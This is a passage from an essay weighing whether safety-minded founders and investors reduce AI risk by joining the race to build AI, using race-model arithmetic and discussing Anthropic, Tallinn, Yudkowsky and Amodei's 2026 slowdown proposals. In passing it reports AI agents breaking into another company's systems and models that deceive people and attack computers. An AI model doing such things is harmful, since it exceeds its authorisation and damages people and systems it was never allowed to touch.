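0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

By joining, the new company has lowered the risk by 2 percentage points, but competition also makes everyone hurry. The company has still done some good if the extra haste adds 1 point, but it has made things worse if the haste adds 3, however careful it is. Its care helps directly only if it wins, which it probably won't, while its presence hurries the others either way. The company can make up for some of this by influencing its rivals. If the careless leader follows its example and cuts its own risk from 20% to 19%, the overall risk falls by another 0.8 of a point.

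Now suppose that five groups of founders think this through separately. Each expects to remove 2 points of risk and add 1 through haste, for a net gain of 1 point, so all five start companies. They overtake the old leader, and each has a one in five chance of finishing first. But only one of them is as careful as it believes. The other four turn out to be just like the company they meant to replace:

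0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% + 5 × 1% = 23%

Five groups of people who wanted to make the world safer have raised the risk by 3 points.

It is tempting to blame the number of companies, but that is only part of the trouble. If all five had been careful, the risk would have been 10% plus 5%, or 15%, which is better than where they started. The plan failed because four of the five misjudged themselves. If *q* is the chance that a company is as careful as it thinks, then on average it removes 2 × *q* points by joining and adds 1. So it should join only if *q* is more than a half. In the example *q* was one in five, so each founder should have expected to do harm:

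2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6

Five companies at −0.6 each account for the 3 points. Each founder needed to ask how often people who feel this sure of their own carefulness turn out to be right, which didn't require predicting what the other four would do.

### What a race does to careful people

In this example, a careful company stays careful however hard its rivals push it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not make that assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), written two years before OpenAI was founded.

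In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets its capability by luck and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

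Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety a little is slightly more likely to win, but runs slightly more danger if it does. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the point at which no team would gain by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, every team settles on the same level:

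safety = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

Here *n* is the number of teams, and *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If the answer is above 1, the teams take every precaution.

When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the risk of disaster 50%, and five teams choose 0.2, which makes it 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams take every precaution and eliminate the risk, but with five teams it only falls to 60%. Information can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams and enmity at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if they know each other's exact capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead.

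Any of these teams would take full precautions if it had no rivals. A careful newcomer therefore makes the others less careful and becomes less careful itself. People who make the replacement argument tend to overlook this. The argument may also increase enmity. Someone who starts a company because the existing ones can't be trusted with AGI probably thinks a rival's success would be nearly as bad as a disaster, and in the model that attitude is a large part of the danger.

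The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the model's assumptions. If *μ* were 5 or more, even five teams that were bitter enemies would take full precautions. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down and that no government intervenes. Amodei says that responsible practices attract staff and customers, which implies that safety sometimes helps a company win. If he is right, a real race could be a good deal safer than the one in the model.

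### Choosing for everyone who thinks alike

Tallinn's concession to critics of his Anthropic investment rests on functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, now the president of MIRI. Under standard decision theory, you compare the effects of your own act and take other people's choices as given. Under functional decision theory, you choose as if your decision also settled the decision of everyone who reasons the way you do. If a dozen worried investors think exactly as you do, then you should choose between all of you investing and none of you investing.

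Tallinn had cited Wei Dai's refusal to invest as support for the criticism, but Dai, who had invented one of the theory's forerunners, replied that he did not endorse using the theory this way. He suspected that the group whose choices are tied to yours is tiny, perhaps only copies of yourself in other possible universes, because people differ so much in their attitudes to risk, their ethics and whom they trust. His reasons for refusing, such as not wanting to signal approval, did not depend on the theory. When someone later asked whether he regretted missing a return of about 350 times his money, he said no, partly because he found it hard to spend money in ways he was confident would not do more harm than good.

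Tallinn still thought that he and Dai were similar enough for the argument to apply. He defended his investment by saying that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic without him. That is a reasonable answer about one man's investment, but it doesn't answer the policy question of what would have happened if every worried investor had refused to fund Anthropic and the worried engineers who joined it had refused to work there. When Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic, raised a similar point, Tallinn replied that the founders would still have found the money.

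Dai is probably right about the decision theory, because an investor who refuses on the basis of functional decision theory doesn't influence investors who have never heard of it. But part of the objection doesn't depend on the theory, since the founders in the example could have learned from the record of people like themselves, which is ordinary evidence.

### Judging your own carefulness

That record is short and not encouraging. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google with AGI. Amodei and his colleagues started Anthropic partly because they did not trust OpenAI. By Anthropic's own account, at least one earlier group that reasoned as it does turned out not to be careful enough. Two or three companies are far too few to estimate *q*, but their record gives a fourth group of founders little reason to assume that *q* is above a half.

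People are poor judges of how careful they are being when money, status and interesting work depend on the answer. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that its view of AI's progress might be "biased by our work on AI development". Tallinn has noticed that technology investors rarely consider that a new company might do more harm than good. At an event in San Francisco, he heard chief executives talk about creating lots of side effects for other people, as if these could only be good.

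Ellen argued in 2025 that Anthropic's founders had been accelerating AI since before Anthropic existed. Amodei helped lead the team at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ellen relies on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to enlarge its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would gain a lead and could use the time to make them safe. Some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. But OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3, against Amodei's wishes, and most of Anthropic's future founders had co-authored a paper, which competitors could read, showing how predictably models improve with size.

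Some of these researchers also thought that going faster would be safer in the long run, because if AI developed slowly while chips kept getting cheaper, somebody might later enlarge a model enormously in one jump. Ellen replies that buying more chips encourages manufacturers to make more, and that a reckless company could use the same excuse. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, disagrees and thinks in retrospect that the danger of a sudden jump was real, and that reducing it was probably worth more than the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed.

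Ellen says openly that the critique is one-sided, and it gives Anthropic's safety research very little credit. Its best point is that AI developers lacked the control their plans required. Amodei's plan at OpenAI depended on other people holding the model back, and they didn't. Hassabis's plan to build up a lead at DeepMind and then stop also failed, because competitors appeared. Ellen's remark that "'Less reckless' is still reckless" is true, but it doesn't refute the replacement argument, which requires only that a developer be less reckless than whoever would take its place.

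A company may also have misjudged how much it would speed up its rivals. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, but it later released some that it described as being at the frontier. Someone who joined with that impression could have thought that Anthropic would speed up its rivals only slightly, and would have had reason to reconsider after the later releases.

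### A risk that other people did not choose

In a discussion on *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, one participant asked whether being killed by OpenAI's AI is any different from being killed by Anthropic's. It makes no difference to the victims, but the replacement argument is about how likely they are to be killed at all. In the first version of the example, which leaves out the effect of haste, the new company lowers everybody's risk from 20% to 18%, even though its own machine has a 2% chance of killing them.

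Suppose a passenger on a bus pushes a drunk driver aside and takes the wheel. She may crash too, but the other passengers can hardly complain that she put them in danger without asking. They could complain if she had hours to ask them, most of them wanted the bus to stop, and she kept driving because she was sure another drunk would take the wheel if she pulled over.

AI companies have had years to ask the public what it wants. Most Americans now say that AI is developing too fast, so a company that justifies building AI on the grounds that others would build it anyway owes everybody else a serious effort to make slowing down possible. Anthropic seems to accept some of this. Askell and colleagues write that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that Anthropic takes "full responsibility" for what it does in the world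 as it is.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the replacement argument. They argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's will kill everyone, no matter who builds it. On this view, a company's care makes almost no difference. If a careless leader brought a 99% risk and a careful one 97%, a careful newcomer with a one in five chance of winning would lower the risk by only 0.4 percentage points, but its entry might bring extinction a year closer.

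They also deny that superintelligence is inevitable. They want an international treaty to ban its development and supervise large collections of AI chips. Torres notes that in 2023 Yudkowsky already wanted countries to be willing to bomb data centres that broke such an agreement.

Torres, with good reason, includes Yudkowsky among the people who did most to start the race, and Yudkowsky may be accountable for that. But he no longer takes part in it, so following Chomsky's advice would not require him to stop anything, and his present position is consistent even if it is wrong.

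Amodei is hopeful that engineers can make AI safe and has doubted that governments can agree to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the engineering is hopeless with present methods but that a treaty might work. Neither side has much precedent to cite, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence and no group of countries has ever banned a technology this profitable.

### Amodei's proposals to slow down

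Amodei had earlier called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but in September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

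He still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compared studying the models of 2023 to learn about dangerous AI with studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". The models of 2026 can deceive people and attack computers, so he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. His point about experiments is fair, but it leaves out the other uses of a pause, such as writing laws and negotiating with China, which also take years.

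Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside every leading company, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian countries. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported him. Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

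At the end of November Amodei followed this with an outline for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five parts:

- **Risk assessments** whenever a leading company starts to train a new model or use it internally, and not only at release
- **Compulsory testing**, with regulators able to block a release, a training run or internal use
- **Embedded evaluators**, with access similar to an employee's
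- **A speed limit**, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency said so, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work
- **Pacing**, under which an agency could block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety

Amodei did not suggest what those levels should be. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Six weeks is about an eighth of the shorter period Amodei had said would be useful. He described the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

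David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, calls this kind of plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He accused Anthropic of it in October 2025. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), by August 2026 he was comparing the regulator Amodei wanted to the American driving licence department, where everyone queues. He thought China would win as a result. Axios reports that he said much the same of the November plan. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that costly rules would protect established companies from new ones. It also questions how independent the evaluators would be. METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic is paying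 another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

The doubts about evaluators are serious, but a law could address them by having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators. The complaint about new companies is weaker, because Amodei wants the rules to apply only to companies at the frontier. The speed limit would also restrain whoever has the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. Slowing every leading company could still preserve Anthropic's position, and people there have almost certainly noticed, but the rule could be a good one even if it benefits the company that proposed it.

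### Contradiction or bad judgement?

A backer contradicts himself if he believes his work makes catastrophe more likely and also says that preventing catastrophe matters more to him than anything the work could achieve. Few of the people in this history have admitted to both. Altman's email to Musk in 2015 was consistent, because he thought AI was coming anyway and that Google was the wrong company to build it. Someone who thinks his work raises the risk but expects enormous benefits is also consistent. However, he is risking other people's lives and shouldn't tell them he is doing it for their safety.

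People would also contradict themselves in practice if they said AI was coming regardless while working to defeat laws that might slow it. Ellen accuses Anthropic of something close to this. Anthropic at first declined to support a 2024 California AI safety bill. It wanted the state to punish companies after a disaster instead of enforcing standards beforehand. It gave the bill lukewarm support after amendments, and the governor vetoed it. Amodei now wants regulators to be able to block a training run before any harm is done, which brings him closer to his critics on this point.

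Anthropic comes closest to contradicting itself over when it would stop. In 2023 it wrote that AI safety might prove unsolvable, in which case nobody should build very advanced AI, and that it should always act as though this *may* be true unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The first rule treats a lack of evidence as a reason for caution, while the second lets Anthropic carry on until something convinces it to stop. METR had just found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Anthropic can reply that "acting as though it may be true" means taking care and doing more research, which it does, and the wording allows that. But someone who joined in 2023 because of the first rule could reasonably feel that the company had weakened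 it.

Most of the other charges against the worried backers are about judgement. They may have overestimated how careful they would be, underestimated how much they would speed up their rivals, or given up too early on getting governments to act. These mistakes are no less serious than hypocrisy, since an honest founder who misjudges the effects of building AI adds as much danger as a cynical one.

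The September statements also make the replacement argument harder to use. When Altman wrote to Musk in 2015, "someone else will build it" meant Google. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have now all said they support slowing down, so "someone else" now mainly means China, or a rival who might cheat. Those are real worries, but inspectors and treaties can address them. If one of the four companies refused a slowdown that its rivals had accepted and outsiders could check, it could no longer say that it was racing for the sake of safety.
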